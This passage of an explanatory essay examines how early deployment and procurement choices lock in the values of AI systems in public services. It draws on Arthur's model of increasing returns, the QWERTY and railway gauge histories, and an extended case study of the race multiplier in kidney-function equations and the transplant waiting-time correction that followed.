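# How Early Deployment Choices Lock In the Values of AI Systems in Public Services

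## What gets locked in, and how early choices harden

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to answer citizens' questions, draft letters, check claims for fraud and decide who gets help first. Each system contains value choices about whose interests count, which errors are worse, and what the system will refuse or favour. Some of these choices come from the public body itself, but many come from a company, a contractor or another government that built the system earlier for somebody else. Lock-in occurs when an early choice persists because leaving it has become too expensive or too hard to organise. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain typewriter keyboards and other technical standards, and political scientists later applied it to laws and agencies. A government that uses AI can be locked in to a supplier, a set of values, or both.

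Suppose a benefits office puts a chatbot on its website to answer claimants' questions about what counts as income and how to appeal. A contractor built the chatbot on a large language model from an AI company. Caseworkers use the same model to summarise files, and a separate program scores claims for fraud. Within a year, the language model is the default, meaning that staff and citizens use it unless someone deliberately picks another. Nobody at the office ever met to discuss whether the chatbot should mention benefits that claimants don't ask about, or how wary it should be of questions about cash earnings, but it still handles both in a particular way.

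### Where the value choices sit

| Layer | A value choice it can hold | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, the material a model learns from | Which languages and kinds of claimant the model handles well | The AI company | Months, usually with a new model |
| Post-training, the later training that gives a model its manner, refusals and preferences | Whether it explains appeals or sends people to a lawyer | The AI company; also the office, if it holds its own copy of the model and has skilled staff | Weeks to months |
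| System prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before any user writes | Whether to mention the hardship fund unasked | The office or its contractor | Minutes to edit, longer to test |
| Filters, separate programs that block questions or answers | Whether a question about undeclared earnings counts as help with fraud | The AI company or cloud host, with some settings open to customers | Hours to days |
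| Decision thresholds | How high a fraud score must be before payment stops | The office, or a contractor on its orders | Minutes to edit, longer to approve |
| The office's own rules | Who qualifies, and who has to prove what | Managers, ministers or the legislature | Weeks to years |

These times are approximate, and contracts lengthen them. Changing a threshold means editing a single number, but the change order and the auditor's signature can take three months.

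The cutoff score is also the clearest value choice in the table. Suppose the fraud program scores every claim from 0 to 100. If the office stops payment on claims that score 60 or higher, it might catch 90 false claims and cut off 300 honest claimants. With a cutoff of 80, it might catch 40 false claims and cut off 60 honest claimants. The office can't determine from the data which result it should prefer.

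Other choices are harder to see, and how hard depends on the kind of system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI into five classes, from rules that programmers write by hand to agents that act on their own. Florida, Texas and California have used benefits eligibility platforms with hand-written rules. An expert can at least read a rule that caused harm in these systems, but may still not see the problem. For example, a rule that rejects anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment looks neutral but can exclude women who took maternity leave.

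A chatbot built on a large language model is a general-purpose system, and an outside company usually gathers the data and trains it. When such a system produces discriminatory results, Rystrøm and colleagues point out, the agency struggles to tell whether the data, the design or the prompts caused the problem. They cite MyCity, New York City's chatbot for business owners, which wrongly told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city had not tested it enough on local law. To correct an error like that, an agency first has to find its source, and the part of the system it can change most easily may not be the one at fault.

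### Tied to a supplier, tied to a value

Supplier lock-in occurs when leaving a vendor would cost more than the user is willing or able to pay. This switching cost includes retraining, rebuilding, testing and reapproval. Value lock-in occurs when those responsible for a value choice would now choose differently, but the choice persists because changing it costs too much or nobody is able to change it. The benefits office can have either kind of lock-in without the other.

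| | The office can change the value choice | The office wants to change it and cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **It can afford to leave the supplier** | It moves to a rival model and, in the same month, tells it to explain appeals in full | Three vendors bid every year, but the acceptance test requires a match with past decisions, so each winner reproduces the old six-month rule |
| **It cannot afford to leave** | Its case files open only in one vendor's software, but that vendor lets it set its own prompt and threshold | The model will not discuss undeclared earnings, the vendor declines to alter it, and a move would eat the year's budget |

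Even in a competitive chatbot market, an office will keep its old rule if its acceptance test requires each new system to follow it. An office can also revise its system's values every year while depending on the same vendor for decades.

A supplier's update does not fit neatly into the grid. Suppose the AI company retrains the model, and the chatbot starts answering every question about appeals with advice to see a lawyer. The office now has a new value choice, made by the supplier. This is not value lock-in as defined above, because the old value choice did not persist. Nor is it a value correction, which is a deliberate later change to a value choice in a deployed system, because the government did not decide anything. If the office wants the old behaviour back but can neither leave the supplier nor persuade it to restore that behaviour, the new choice becomes a case of value lock-in.

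### Arthur's model of competing technologies

An office can end up with a model whose values it dislikes without anyone forcing it to. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how adopters who choose sensibly, one after another, can lead a whole economy down a path that may not be the best one. He had already described the mechanism in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

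Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order. Each adopter must choose on arrival because its old equipment has failed, and it keeps what it picks. Half of the adopters, the R type, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S type, prefer B. Both technologies show increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more attractive as more adopters choose it. With chatbots, this added appeal might come from contractors who know the product or from a neighbouring office's tested prompts. For each technology, an adopter adds its natural preference to the benefit from earlier adoptions, then chooses the one with the higher total.

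In the table, n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> count earlier adopters. The numbers come from an encyclopedia article on path dependence by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, who adapted them from Arthur. Path dependence means that today's outcome depends on earlier events and choices, not only on present conditions.

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | A, with numbers | B, with numbers |
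|---|---|---|---|---|
| R type, prefers A | a<sub>R</sub> + r·n<sub>A</sub> | b<sub>R</sub> + r·n<sub>B</sub> | 10 + 0.1·n<sub>A</sub> | 8 + 0.1·n<sub>B</sub> |
| S type, prefers B | a<sub>S</sub> + s·n<sub>A</sub> | b<sub>S</sub> + s·n<sub>B</sub> | 8 + 0.1·n<sub>A</sub> | 10 + 0.1·n<sub>B</sub> |

An S-type adopter gives up B for A when

8 + 0.1·n<sub>A</sub> > 10 + 0.1·n<sub>B</sub>, so 0.1·(n<sub>A</sub> − n<sub>B</sub>) > 2, so n<sub>A</sub> − n<sub>B</sub> > 20.

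Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even adopters who prefer B pick A, so the lead can only grow. In general, the barrier is (b<sub>S</sub> − a<sub>S</sub>)/s, the strength of the preference for B divided by what each earlier adoption adds. A ministry holds out longer if it cares a great deal about its chatbot's values, and switches sooner if the benefits of common use are large. R-type adopters face the same barrier in the other direction.

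Let seven ministries choose in turn, each bringing ten offices with it, so that every choice moves the count by ten.

| Turn | Ministry prefers | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | It picks | Offices on A | Offices on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 40 | 10 |
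| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 50 | 10 |
| 7 | B | 13 | 11 | A | 60 | 10 |

The last two ministries prefer B but choose A. This isn't a mistake, since each gets more from A once the others have chosen. If the same seven ministries choose in a different order, with the three that prefer B going first, B leads by 30 after three turns. The next ministry prefers A but would get 10 from A and 11 from B, so it chooses B, as do the remaining three, which also prefer A.

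Until it crosses a barrier, the lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each adoption. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical note on the model, gives the odds. When adopters choose one at a time and follow their own taste in a tie, the barriers are at a lead of 21 for either technology, and A wins from a lead of x with probability (x + 21)/42. (The note swaps the two outcomes in its formula for this even case, but its general formula is right.) With no lead, A's chance of winning is one half. With a lead of ten, which one keen minister could supply, it is 74 per cent.

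Lock-in also comes after fewer adoptions when each purchase is larger. In random walks like this one, the average number of choices before lock-in is the square of the lead required. When adopters choose one at a time, the required lead is 21, so lock-in takes 441 adoptions on average. When ministries choose for ten offices each, a lead of three ministries is enough, so lock-in takes nine choices on average. Those nine choices cover 90 offices, about a fifth of the 441 adoptions needed otherwise.

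Early choices do not lock in under constant or diminishing returns. If one option becomes less attractive as it spreads, later adopters choose the less popular option, and the two end up with about equal market shares whatever order the adopters arrive in. Arthur found that with increasing returns, an observer who knows every adopter's preferences still cannot predict the winner, the winner may be the worse option, and small subsidies stop working. In Puffert's example, an S-type adopter needs a grant worth more than 3 points to pick B when A leads by 50, and more than 8 points when A leads by 100.

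Two of Arthur's assumptions fit AI poorly. He assumed that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices strategically, but AI companies do both and can offer introductory prices. He also assumed that later changes to a technology don't affect those who have already adopted it, but a supplier that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it for every adopter overnight. A government can therefore be locked in to a product without being locked in to the values the product had when the government adopted it.

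Lock-in also has to be sustained. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, reran the model as a computer simulation in which adopters' preferences followed a bell curve instead of falling into two groups. They then switched off the increasing returns at various points, and concluded that no lock-in lasts unless stabilising returns continue. The simulation doesn't show how often such returns stop in practice, but it suggests that anyone who wants to undo a lock-in could look for whatever still rewards new adopters for following earlier ones.

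### Typewriters and railway track

Unlike the adopters in Arthur's model, real adopters already have trained staff and half-worn equipment. The economic historian Paul David made this central to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), which examines why keyboards still use a layout from the 1870s. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had rearranged the keys of his writing machine to stop the typebars from jamming, and Remington took on its manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 machines with the layout, and rivals had begun to sell designs that did not need it. Touch typing came next, and its teachers adapted it to the Remington keyboard from the beginning. Typists learned the layout that offices already had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. By the mid-1890s, the industry was settling on QWERTY.

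David drew three conditions from the story. The parts have to fit each other, as a keyboard has to fit a typist's memory (he called this technical interrelatedness). Wider use has to lower the cost for each user (increasing returns). And the investment has to be hard to undo, as a typist's training is. He also noticed that rearranging keys was cheap for manufacturers and getting cheaper, while retraining typists grew more expensive, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

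The benefits office is in a similar position. Where vendors share an interface, an engineer may replace one language model with another in days, but the caseworkers' habits, form letters and case categories that developed around the old model take far longer to change. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares an organisation's information channels and codes to highly durable capital equipment, and the comparison fits case categories fairly well.

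Researchers disagree about how much worse QWERTY is than its rivals. David relied on US Navy experiments in which retraining on one rival, the Dvorak keyboard, paid for itself within ten days. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later showed that this evidence was dubious, as Puffert recounts, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six per cent. The ergonomics specialist Donald Norman estimates it at about ten per cent. Puffert accepts that switching would probably not repay its cost, but still thinks historical events determined which keyboard became standard. The case is fair evidence that early events can decide a standard, though only weak evidence that the resulting losses are large.

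Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a closer parallel to a value choice because it is a measurement built into everyone's equipment, not a product anyone sells. Puffert traces the standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches to the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson gained his experience. Stephenson used it on the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, though his rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. The builders of many early lines in Britain, continental Europe and North America then modeled their lines on that railway. In each new region, the gauge often depended on which engineer happened to decide.

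Engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge than Stephenson's, and none of the gauge-specific equipment from his day remains in use, yet more than half of the world's railway routes use his gauge. All three of David's conditions contributed. Track and wheels wear out at different times, so every replacement has to fit what remains. A new line benefits from matching its neighbours. Conversion means rebuilding a great deal at once, and one estimate of the cost for Spain, whose gauge differs from that of France, was five billion dollars. This resembles value lock-in without supplier lock-in, because a railway could buy locomotives from any maker who would build to its gauge but had no practical way to change the gauge itself.

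Some early choices of railway gauge were later reversed. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s. Once through traffic became valuable, it moved to one standard fairly quickly because railways merged into larger systems or cooperated. Costly differences persisted where regions with an unusual gauge had grown large before anyone recognized the value of a common gauge.

### Why governments find it harder to turn back

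*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) argues that political institutions are at least as prone to increasing returns as markets are. It starts from Arthur's four sources of increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning by use, the gains from doing what others do, and the wish to back the likely winner. An agency that introduces a new eligibility system encounters all four.

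Part of his answer is that people cannot leave. Unlike a worker with a bad boss, who can look for another job, a claimant cannot take her claim to a rival benefits office, and the rules bind her whether or not she approves of them. Most political goals also need many people to act together, so each waits to see whether the others will act. Those who hold authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour. A fraud unit whose budget rises with the number of flagged claims, for example, has a reason to want a say over the threshold for flagging them. Political performance is also hard to judge. A firm can tell from falling sales that its product is poor, but an office with a poor chatbot may see fewer appeals and take that for success, since people tend to accept evidence that fits what they already believe and filter out the rest.

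Pierson argues that bad choices are even harder to reverse in government, because the pressures that lead firms to correct them are weak there. Few agencies face competitors. Politicians have short time horizons, and a minister who pays for a correction this year may have left office before anyone benefits. Constitutions and procedures are often designed to protect existing arrangements.

Legal rules can account for much of the cost of replacing an old system, as they did with Britain's coal wagons. The wagons were small and antiquated, and the historian Peter Scott, whose work Puffert summarises, estimated that modern ones would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the old wagons ran until the mid-twentieth century. Collieries owned many of them, and regulation required the railways either to haul them at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. The railways would also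 have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. After the Second World War the state nationalised both industries, and the wagons were quickly replaced. A benefits office that can't afford to correct its AI system could ask how much of the cost comes from engineering and how much from contracts and approval rules that could be rewritten.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a "dilemma of control" in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, attributes the later obstruction to groups that form around a technology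 and want it to continue.

A benefits office can most easily change how its chatbot talks about appeals in the first month, before it has any appeal statistics. Three years later, the figures may show that claimants who used the chatbot appealed half as often as others with equally good cases. By then the office has cut its appeals staff to match the lower number of appeals. The difficulty of making changes also varies by layer. The system prompt remains easy to edit, even after other things have come to depend on it, but the office could never edit the supplier's post-training.

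### The objection from foresight and price

Much of this may be overstated. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argued that writers on the subject treat three claims of very different strength as one. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm, as when a man keeps parting his hair on the left because he once started that way. In the second-degree form, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time, so calling it inefficient means little. In the third-degree form, people choose or keep the worse option even though someone knows of a better one and the gain from choosing it would exceed the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis held that only the third form conflicts with standard economics, and they doubted that anybody had found a real example of it.

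In another of Arthur's tables, all adopters have the same tastes. Option A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Option B's starts at 4 and rises by 3 for every ten. The payoffs are equal at 30 earlier adoptions, and B's is higher after that. But adopters who consider only their immediate payoff all choose A, so no one ever adopts B.

Liebowitz and Margolis replied that people look further ahead than that. If everyone can foresee the payoffs, and what they gain depends on the final number of users, it is a stable outcome for all of them to choose B. If somebody owns B, the owner can subsidise early adopters and recover the money from later ones, and can outbid the owner of A because B creates more wealth in total. Liebowitz and Margolis put the total payoff for a hundred adopters at 1,450 for A and 2,090 for B. Counting ten adopters at each of the table's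 first ten steps gives 1,450 for A and 1,750 for B, so they seem to have overstated the gap, but B's owner still wins the bidding.

Puffert answered that people have the least foresight where lock-in happens, with new products in untested markets. Adopters and suppliers may all believe that the early leader will stay ahead. He added that path dependence also affects who wins and who loses, which the three degrees of path dependence do not address.

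In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David (2000) objected that Liebowitz and Margolis had defined serious lock-in as a state that everyone could profitably leave at once, even after paying the full cost of leaving. Rational people would leave such a state before anyone could study it. He and Arthur used lock-in to mean a trapping region, a stable state that a system leaves only when an outside force changes its structure. He also distinguished remedies that private parties can arrange from those that need the state, and pointed out that today's cost of leaving may result from earlier, avoidable haste. Some of the money spent on patching an old system looks like investment but covers costs that were put off earlier.

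The critics have stronger evidence on consumer products. They made a good case that VHS, the videotape format that beat Sony's Betamax, was no worse for home users, and the large claims for the Dvorak keyboard have not held up. But the mechanisms they rely on apply poorly to a benefits office. As Pierson observed, nobody can patent a better institution and live off the proceeds, and no investor profits from a fairer fraud threshold. Governments can, however, coordinate well when they choose to. A ministry can order all its offices to switch systems on the same day, which typists could never do with keyboards. The critics' objection is therefore stronger within one government than between governments, where nobody can give such an order.

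### Where efficiency runs out

The three degrees all need an agreed measure of better and worse. Liebowitz and Margolis use the discounted value of total social benefit, but disputes over values are very often about what belongs in that total. Suppose one fraud threshold catches 90 people and wrongly cuts off 300, while the other catches 40 and wrongly cuts off 60. A treasury official and a claimants' lawyer can accept all these figures and still disagree about which outcome is worse. Neither better foresight nor a lower price will settle that disagreement.

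The scale also classifies such disputes oddly. In Arthur's basic model, some adopters prefer A and others prefer B, and neither outcome is best for everyone. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, this is first-degree path dependence, which is harmless. That label is fair if A and B differ in menu layout, but if they differ in whom they refuse, it overlooks the loss to ministries that end up with the system they didn't prefer.

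Arthur's model leaves out claimants. Its payoffs go to adopters, and a person whom a system wrongly turns away did not adopt it, so her loss counts only as far as the ministry chooses to count it. David made a related point about economics in general when he wrote that questions of equity, as well as waste, depend on these processes.

Value lock-in avoids the problem of the common measure because it depends only on whether those responsible would now choose differently and whether they can. This test has a weakness, because those responsible change. If a new government wants to remove its predecessor's safeguard against discrimination but cannot, that also counts as lock-in, though many people would say the safeguard is working. Deciding whether a particular lock-in is bad still requires an argument about the value in question.

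### How a choice travels between governments

Political scientists who study how policies spread usually distinguish four channels: coercion, competition, learning and imitation. These channels overlap in practice, and a critic may see imitation where the minister who adopted the policy sees learning.

Under coercion, a stronger government or a lender makes adoption a condition of something the recipient needs. Under competition, a government adopts because others have done so and it would lose trade, investment or compatibility if it didn't. New railways nearly always took the gauge of the line they joined, even when their engineers wanted another. A government that learns looks at results elsewhere and adopts what seems to have worked. Learning is the most reassuring of these channels, but it is limited to the results that the pioneer measured. If the first benefits office published its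 waiting times but never counted abandoned appeals, its followers learn only about waiting times. A government that imitates copies whoever looks modern or successful, without checking the results. Some of the builders who modeled their lines on the Liverpool and Manchester Railway must have studied it, while others must have heard that it was the one to copy.

The channels affect different parts of Arthur's payoffs. Competition raises the weight that adopters give to earlier adoptions, learning and imitation shift their natural preferences, and coercion adds a fixed amount to the payoff of one option. Coercion can affect later choices even after it ends. Suppose every ministry prefers B, and a lender offers 3 points to any that takes A. With the grant, A is worth 11 to the first ministry and B is worth 10, so it takes A, and the next two do the same. The lender then withdraws the offer.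 The fourth ministry also prefers B, but because thirty offices already use A, A is worth 11 to it even without the grant, and B is worth 10.

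## The race multiplier in the kidney function formula

For about two decades, American laboratories reported better kidney function for Black patients than for other patients with the same blood test result, age and sex, because the formula they used included a race multiplier. The two main US kidney organisations recommended a formula without the multiplier in 2021, and from 2023 transplant hospitals restored waiting time to more than 21,000 people who had lost it because of the multiplier.

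### Estimating what the kidneys do

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Doctors can measure it by infusing a marker such as iothalamate and tracking how fast the body clears it, but this is laborious, costly and invasive. Instead, doctors usually estimate GFR from the creatinine in a blood sample. Muscles produce creatinine and the kidneys remove it, so a high level suggests the kidneys are failing. It can also mean the patient is muscular, eats a lot of protein or takes certain medicines. The formulas for estimated GFR (eGFR) include age and sex to account for some of these other influences.

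Doctors base several decisions on the result, which is given in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. A healthy adult under the age of 60 scores above 90. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) gives the cut-offs in international guidelines: assessment and treatment below 60, referral to a kidney specialist below 30, and listing for a transplant at 20 or less.

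### What the researchers measured and what they assumed

The first widely used equation with a race term dates from 1999. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, trace it to the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease study, a trial of low-protein diets. Using direct measurements of GFR, the researchers fitted the equation to 1,070 patients and tested it on another 558. Black patients had more creatinine in their blood than White patients with the same measured GFR, age and sex. A formula that ignored this would have underestimated Black patients' kidney function, so the researchers multiplied their estimates by 1.21. In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants. At the same creatinine level, sex and age, measured GFR was on average 15.9 per cent higher in the Black participants,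 and the group set its multiplier at 1.159.

The multiplier was therefore based on real measurements, but turning an average from particular studies into a rule for every Black patient was a judgement. In the 1999 study, staff had assigned race by skin colour, and the analysis counted 127 Hispanic, Asian and "other" patients as White. A large share of the Black participants behind the 2009 equation came from a single trial of people with high blood pressure that excluded people with diabetes. The 1999 paper attributed the difference to greater average muscle mass, though neither equation included muscle mass. Mohottige and colleagues point out that the studies the paper cited used convenience samples and unvalidated methods of assessing muscle.

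Williams answers that the multiplier came from measured GFR, not from a theory about muscle, so a weak explanation doesn't make it inaccurate. That is correct, but the cause still matters for deciding whom the multiplier fits, and researchers know only part of it. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity*, a British study, cites an American analysis in which the gap shrank from 20 to 3.3 per cent once the equation included body composition. *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* links higher creatinine to gene variants that are more common in people with African ancestry. In several African countries, and among some Black patients in Europe, the multiplier made the estimates worse. Race was a proxy for other factors, and it was a better proxy in some populations than in others.

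Developing the formula also meant choosing how to weigh overestimates against underestimates. Overestimating kidney function delays diagnosis, referral and transplant, while underestimating it can lead to needless treatment or a reduced drug dose. A statistical fit treats the two errors roughly alike, but a patient near a cut-off has good reason to weigh them differently.

### One patient at the cut-off

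Take a 59-year-old man with 3.5 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood. For men whose creatinine is above 0.9, the 2009 equation is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)<sup>−1.209</sup> × 0.993<sup>age</sup>, multiplied by 1.159 if the patient is Black.

Under the US rule described in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022), a patient on the transplant list starts to accrue waiting time when their eGFR is 20 or below, or when they start dialysis. A White man on the list with an eGFR of 18 therefore accrues time. If he were Black and not on dialysis, he would not, because the multiplier would raise his estimate to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9.

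A Black man's unadjusted estimate would have to fall to 17.3 before he qualified for the transplant waiting list. If he lost two points a year, he would reach that level about 16 months after a White man with the same blood results. Waiting time counts heavily in deciding who is offered a kidney, so he would stay behind that man for as long as both were on the list.

### How the multiplier spread

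No company owned the multiplier, so anyone could copy it from a journal, and a hospital could drop it without changing suppliers.

Researchers were the first to pass on the race multiplier. The 2009 group reused the 1999 data and kept the assumption that race predicts kidney function. A 2012 equation added a second blood marker, cystatin C, but still raised Black patients' results by 8 per cent, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026). International guidelines directed laboratories to report eGFR with the 2009 equation, according to *The Glomerular Filtration Rate*. Many laboratories still used the 1999 formula, which had the larger multiplier. Williams puts their share in North America at more than 65 per cent.

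Laboratory software then built the multiplier into the reports doctors received. Large chains such as Labcorp and Quest reported two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, and the doctor read the one that seemed to apply. The influence of medical training is harder to document. Doctors learned to read the two results, but Williams credits students and activists with starting the debate that ended the practice.

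Guidelines and common use did more than software to keep the multiplier in place. Software did little because lab reports already showed the result without the multiplier. A hospital that changed its formula alone would produce results that didn't match its neighbours' (a case of increasing returns), and the profession had no quick way to change together. The task force that eventually recommended the change complained that earlier guidelines "have taken years, if not decades, to implement", as Healio (2021) reported.

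The multiplier probably survived mainly because kidney specialists thought it made their estimates more accurate. As long as they believed this, its survival wasn't value lock-in, because those responsible would have chosen it again. Strict lock-in began when the specialists changed their minds and laboratories kept using it.

The transplant rules contributed less obviously. A proposed class action accuses the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that has run the national transplant network, of encouraging hospitals to use the adjustment. UNOS answered that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. Whatever the courts decide, if a rule sets a cut-off of 20 but does not specify the formula, who qualifies depends on the formula the laboratory uses.

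### Replacing the equation

Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, was among the hospitals that adopted a race-neutral calculation before the professional societies recommended one. *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism* reports that the change put one in three of the group's Black patients in a different category.

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force, which compared 26 approaches over ten months. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the task force's criteria, which included accuracy against measured GFR, ease of implementation and the consequences for care. In its final report, published by the societies on 23 September 2021, the task force recommended a new CKD-EPI equation without race and wider use of cystatin C to confirm results (American Society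 of Nephrology, 2021). Northwestern Medicine in Chicago dropped the old calculation 40 days later.

The researchers made the new equation by refitting the whole formula to data without race, which lowered Black patients' results and raised everyone else's. Deleting the multiplier from the old equation would have lowered Black patients' results and left everyone else's unchanged. The table gives the results for two 59-year-old men.

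| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 2009 equation, not Black | 2009 equation, Black | 2021 equation, anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 18.0 | 20.9 | 19.3 |
| 3.3 | 19.4 | 22.4 | 20.7 |

Under the new equation, the Black patient with a creatinine of 3.5 now qualifies for waiting time, while a White patient with a creatinine of 3.3 no longer does.

The task force could only recommend a change, but the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), then run by UNOS, could give orders to every transplant programme in the country. Its board voted on 27 June 2022 to ban race from any eGFR calculation used for transplants, and the ban took effect on 27 July. According to Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, programmes may use any formula without a race variable. Nobody had the authority to order such a change in laboratories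 and clinics outside transplantation, and adoption there has been uneven across health systems, as McGovern was still describing in October 2026 in *From Equation to Equity*.

### Giving the waiting time back

The ban did not help Black patients whose waiting time had already started late, so the network added a retroactive remedy for them. The board considered it on 5 December 2022, and it came into force on 5 January 2023. Every programme had until 3 January 2024 to check its list, tell its patients, apply for corrections and attest that it had finished.

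The committees behind the plan had meant to make the review voluntary, because they expected large programmes to object to the paperwork. Public commenters strongly opposed a voluntary review, arguing that a patient's correction shouldn't depend on which hospital had listed them, and the committees made it compulsory.

They also considered giving every eligible patient the same amount of time, but rejected this because the multiplier had delayed some people by weeks and others by years. Instead, each patient got a new starting date, based on the earliest record that showed a result above 20 with the race adjustment and 20 or below without it. In Poff's example, a patient whose estimate drops from 22 to 19 qualifies, but one whose estimate drops from 14 to 11 does not, because both figures were already under the limit.

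The best proof was an old laboratory report with both results. If the report showed only one, the hospital could calculate the other. Some committee members wanted to exclude patients who had qualified through dialysis, because late referral harms patients of every race and the multiplier might not have caused the delay. The committees included these patients if their records showed that the estimate had crossed 20.

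Progress was slow at first. By 5 July 2023, halfway through the year, only 12 of 232 active programmes had attested that they were done (Howell, 2023, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*). Even so, the network had completed 6,103 corrections, and 506 of the patients had received a kidney. Craig Merritt received his that year, a few days after learning that he would be credited with four years of waiting time, according to the American Kidney Fund.

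In 2026 Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a national evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* gives the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Candidates who received time | 21,119 |
| Median time credited | 1.7 years |
| Longest credit | 21.2 years |
| Total time credited | 51,061 years |
| Change in transplants for Black candidates | 5.3 more per 1,000 listings |
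| Change for all other candidates | Not statistically significant |

After the initial jump, transplant rates for Black candidates gradually fell. Rates for other candidates fell at the same pace, so the policy's effect doesn't seem to have faded. Because the study compares rates before and after the policy, another change at the same time could account for part of the jump.

Donor kidneys are scarce, so moving one patient up a list moves another down. The study found no clear drop in transplants for other candidates, but its margin of error includes a drop of up to 1.8 per 1,000 listings. A loss spread thinly over a group more than twice as large would be hard to detect.

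Many patients received no additional waiting time. At Northwestern, Obayemi and colleagues followed the 274 Black patients whom UNOS had identified as candidates for a correction. Of these, 109 received additional waiting time, averaging 2.7 years, and 104 had no suitable laboratory results in the hospital's records. By the time the hospital reviewed the cases, another 26 patients had left the list, 26 had received a transplant and nine had died. Old results from emergency departments or independent laboratories might have helped some of the 104, but no central archive holds them.

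The remedy also did not help patients who never reached the transplant waiting list. A high estimate of kidney function could delay a patient's first referral to a specialist, years before any transplant programme considered them. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive that getting onto the list remains the challenge, and not only for Black patients.

### Accuracy and drug doses

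Williams objects that the new equation made the estimates worse. These are the average errors he cites, in the same units as eGFR:

| | 2009 equation, with race | 2021 equation, without race |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 3.7 too high | 3.6 too low |
| Everyone else | 0.5 too high | 3.9 too high |

For Black patients, the error is about as large as before but in the opposite direction. For everyone else, it has grown, and the gap between the groups has widened from 3.2 points to 7.5. Williams cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, while 434,000 Black adults would gain one. He prefers separate equations for Black and non-Black patients.

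Defenders of the change have replies, but these don't remove the trade-off. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a review of the evidence, describes two studies central to the debate. One found that an equation refitted without race placed patients in the right disease stage about as often as before, though modest bias remained. The other found larger bias and poorer accuracy. Both found cystatin C promising, because race made no difference to the accuracy of equations based on it. That would answer Williams better than either creatinine formula does, since doctors would no longer have to choose which group gets inaccurate estimates.

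Until cystatin C testing is routine, somebody has to decide which mistake is worse. The task force in effect decided that it was worse to overlook kidney disease in Black patients. That decision is easy to defend, because Black Americans develop kidney failure at two to four times the rate of White Americans, but it is as much a value choice as the earlier decision to use the race multiplier.

The kidneys clear many medicines, so doctors reduce the dose or avoid the drug when eGFR is low. A lower estimate can get a Black patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also leave the same patient with too little of a drug. *Development and validation of a race-agnostic computable phenotype for kidney health* mentions two more possible drawbacks, reduced access to some kinds of imaging and loss of eligibility to donate a kidney. Cancer patients are a particular concern because the studies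 behind the equations typically excluded them, according to *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*.

That last objection applies to the older formulas too. Cancer specialists still use a 1976 formula derived from data on 249 Canadian men in hospital. In June 2026, nearly five years after the task force reported, pharmacists' organisations joined the National Kidney Foundation (2026) in calling for race-free eGFR in decisions about medication.

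### What made the correction possible

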